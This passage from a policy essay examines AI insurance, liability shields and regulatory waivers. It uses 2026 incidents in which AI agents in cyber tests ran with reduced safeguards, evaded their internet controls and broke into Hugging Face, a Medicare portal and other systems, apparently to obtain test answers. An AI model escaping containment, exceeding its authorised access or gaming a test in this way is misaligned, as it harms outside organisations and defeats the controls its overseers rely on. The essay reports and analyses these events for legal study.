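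*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms that mainly fear commercial failure take even less care than their lack of assets would predict. Firms that mainly fear accident claims may take more care than is efficient, because bankruptcy would cost their owners all future profits as well as current assets. Large laboratories, like start-ups, can have reason to fear commercial failure. One estimate put OpenAI's loss in 2024 at $5 billion, so it depended on investors who expected it to keep up with competitors.

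### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance could help cover losses a developer can't pay, but it can also make the developer careless. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund his paper. In his model, firms may take less care than would be best for society because they have too few assets, face fierce competition, are overconfident or hope for a government rescue.

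Insurance adds moral hazard, because the insurer pays for some of the harm. The insurer can counter this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, requiring precautions, leaving them to pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurance makes firms more careful overall only if these measures reduce carelessness by more than the cover increases it. If a firm already takes the right amount of care, an insurer can't improve on it.

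Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to prevent harm. The $1 million safeguard from the earlier examples cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%. Under strict liability, it saves a firm with only $20 million in assets an average of $600,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the law makes the firm insure against the full $100 million, and the insurer can see whether the firm has the safeguard, the insurer charges $2 million with it and $5 million without it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The safeguard then saves the firm $3 million in premiums, so the firm buys it.

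If the insurer can't see whether a firm has the safeguard, it charges the same premium either way. Even a rich firm that would have bought the safeguard if it were uninsured then has no financial reason to.

The law has to require insurance, because the firm with $20 million would not choose to buy it. Without insurance, the firm expects to pay $1 million in damages. With insurance, its cheapest option is to pay $3 million in total for the premium and the safeguard.

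Trout's review of earlier research suggests that insurers try hardest to prevent harm when a single policy exposes them to a very large loss. Insurance seems to have reduced rare but severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have the best record.

But insurers want to reduce claims, and they can sometimes do this without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped policyholders hide damaging information. That tactic is more useful when victims have to prove negligence, so Trout thinks insurance works better alongside strict liability.

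### Whether the leading developers could pay

Trout asks whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay it, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid in 2025, because they would have had to raise money from investors just after a disaster. Their planned stock market listings suggest that they could now raise more, but investors might still refuse.

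The $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can pay, not on how much harm an accident could do. Trout's result therefore suggests that the big companies could pay for a large accident, but it does not show that any of them could pay for a catastrophe.

Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets is not the main problem, since he and Gabriel Weil had both argued earlier that it was. He now gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders and the tendency of competitors to underinvest in safety research that all of them could use. He guesses, on intuition alone, that neither Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nor Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, waiving a safety rule that binds every competitor could reduce care even at companies rich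 enough to pay for their accidents.

AI developers have no guarantee like the one that protected thrifts' depositors. Trout thinks they may come to expect government help anyway, because politicians increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security. That help could be a bailout, emergency services, aid to victims or generous contracts. He found little such help after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, although the companies responsible did rely on public emergency services. A disaster can also lead to harsh regulation instead of help, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did in 1979.

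### What insurers cover

When Trout wrote in late 2025, developers' existing insurance policies probably covered most of the small losses from AI, such as those caused by false information or copyright violations. Few of these policies mentioned AI, and insurers were starting to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups, including Trout's employer, were selling AI-specific cover, but only for small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers.

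Almost no one had insurance against a catastrophe. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim.

Trout proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, and barring them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. He would prefer them to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear plant operators did after Three Mile Island. From conversations with insurers, he expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for about 6–10% of that amount, but that most would refuse to go much above $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million. A $2 billion requirement would need a new insurer, and without one it could halt development.

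### The breaches of 2026

One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes. In July 2026, agents in a test broke into outside computers but caused far less harm.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Arnold and Llerena explain that the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

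Hugging Face detected the breach and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial harm was limited. The agents also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests (*AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

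In an earlier incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

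OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July breach. In a July 29 update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to check what had happened. The company and two outside research firms published technical reports in August, which Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive called for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In early August, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost of the bad publicity to OpenAI in the millions.

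*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider reaction the following month. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to the company's systems. Altman made the same promise. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The interruption was short, since OpenAI released a successor in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI, 2026).

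Legal trouble also followed. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Florida sought to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Four chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit claiming that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI had illegally coordinated their slowdown. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

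### Which of these costs relief would have removed

The table compares a waiver of selected federal agency rules, like those the SANDBOX Act would allow, with immunity from all civil claims by victims.

| Cost or threat to the developer | Would a waiver have removed it? | Would a liability shield have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by organisations whose systems the agents entered | No | Yes |
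| Action by state attorneys general | No | Only if the shield also covered suits by states |
| Federal prosecution for hacking | No | No |
| EU investigations and fines | No | No |
| Antitrust suit over the slowdown | No | No |
| Bad publicity, paused training and a withheld model | No | No |

A waiver would have done very little for OpenAI. The United States had no general federal rule on how to contain an AI model during a test, so an agency had almost nothing to waive. The SANDBOX Act would not let agencies waive statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking law. An EU sandbox could have protected OpenAI from some European fines if the company had followed an agreed plan in good faith. OpenAI may not need that protection if the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing covers the breach.

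A full liability shield would have prevented Hugging Face from suing OpenAI for its losses, but a lawsuit may have been one of OpenAI's smaller worries. Illinois's proposed shield would not have applied, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The antitrust suit is unusual because it would punish companies for slowing down. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Such a waiver might make developers more careful, since each loses less by delaying a release if its competitors delay theirs. It would need tight limits to stop the companies from using safety talks to fix prices.

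OpenAI's largest losses so far probably came from the publicity and from its own decision to stop work, and regulatory relief would have prevented neither. But publicity can hurt a company only once people find out about the incident. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, whereas OpenAI avoided criticism over the Medicare breach for about three months. A little-known start-up might also attract much less attention than OpenAI did.

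### Did liability fail, or was there too little of it?

Ordinary liability law applied to OpenAI in July, and the breach happened anyway. Someone who doubts that lawsuits make companies careful could conclude that a liability shield would have made little difference. Lau and colleagues mention a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, the pressure to release outweighed the fear of liability.

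It may have been weak because the company had little to fear from the courts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry's safety standards are still being developed. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that OpenAI's case begins to look like negligence, because the company chose to turn off safeguards in a test environment it had not adequately contained. The article also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, co-author of the study of old aircraft, who calls the harm such a test causes outsiders "a classic externality".

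Victims might not recover their losses even if they prove negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend negligence law to cover economic harm when an AI model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, which suggests that the law does not reliably cover it now. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI program breaks in without human direction. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, British criminal law may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of such an attack.

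The law could become stricter. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. Victims might then no longer have to prove that the developer itself was careless.

Suppose better isolation for a test costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm, but victims would win only 30% of the time. Better isolation would then save the developer only $300,000 in expected damages, so liability alone would not persuade it to pay. A breach in this case would suggest that liability was too weak, and shielding the developer from lawsuits would weaken it further. A 2024 Lawfare article argues that lawsuits have limited power over the most advanced AI but can help fill the gap until governments regulate it properly.

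OpenAI may also not have expected what its agents would do, much as Scaled Composites did not expect a test pilot to release the locks early. A penalty has little effect on a company that thinks the accident won't happen. But Dean Ball and Trout had both described the general danger of models escaping and harming outsiders. After July, no leading developer could easily claim surprise, and Independent Tribune reports that repeated incidents make later ones more foreseeable, which should help victims prove negligence.

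The incidents don't show which explanation is right. Every American developer faced much the same uncertain liability, so there is no shielded company to compare with OpenAI, and any breaches that liability prevented left no record. The disclosures after July don't show that companies ignored the lesson, either. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Since then the companies have added controls and outside evaluators and come under much more public scrutiny. If breaches become rarer, any of these changes could be the reason.

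Europe may soon provide better evidence. Axios reports that an EU directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. A model still in internal testing is not a commercial product, so the directive may do little for people harmed by a test. If accidents become rarer with released products but not in internal tests, stronger liability would be one plausible reason. Researchers would need to count both kinds of accident before and after the directive takes effect, and developers would have to report the ones in testing.
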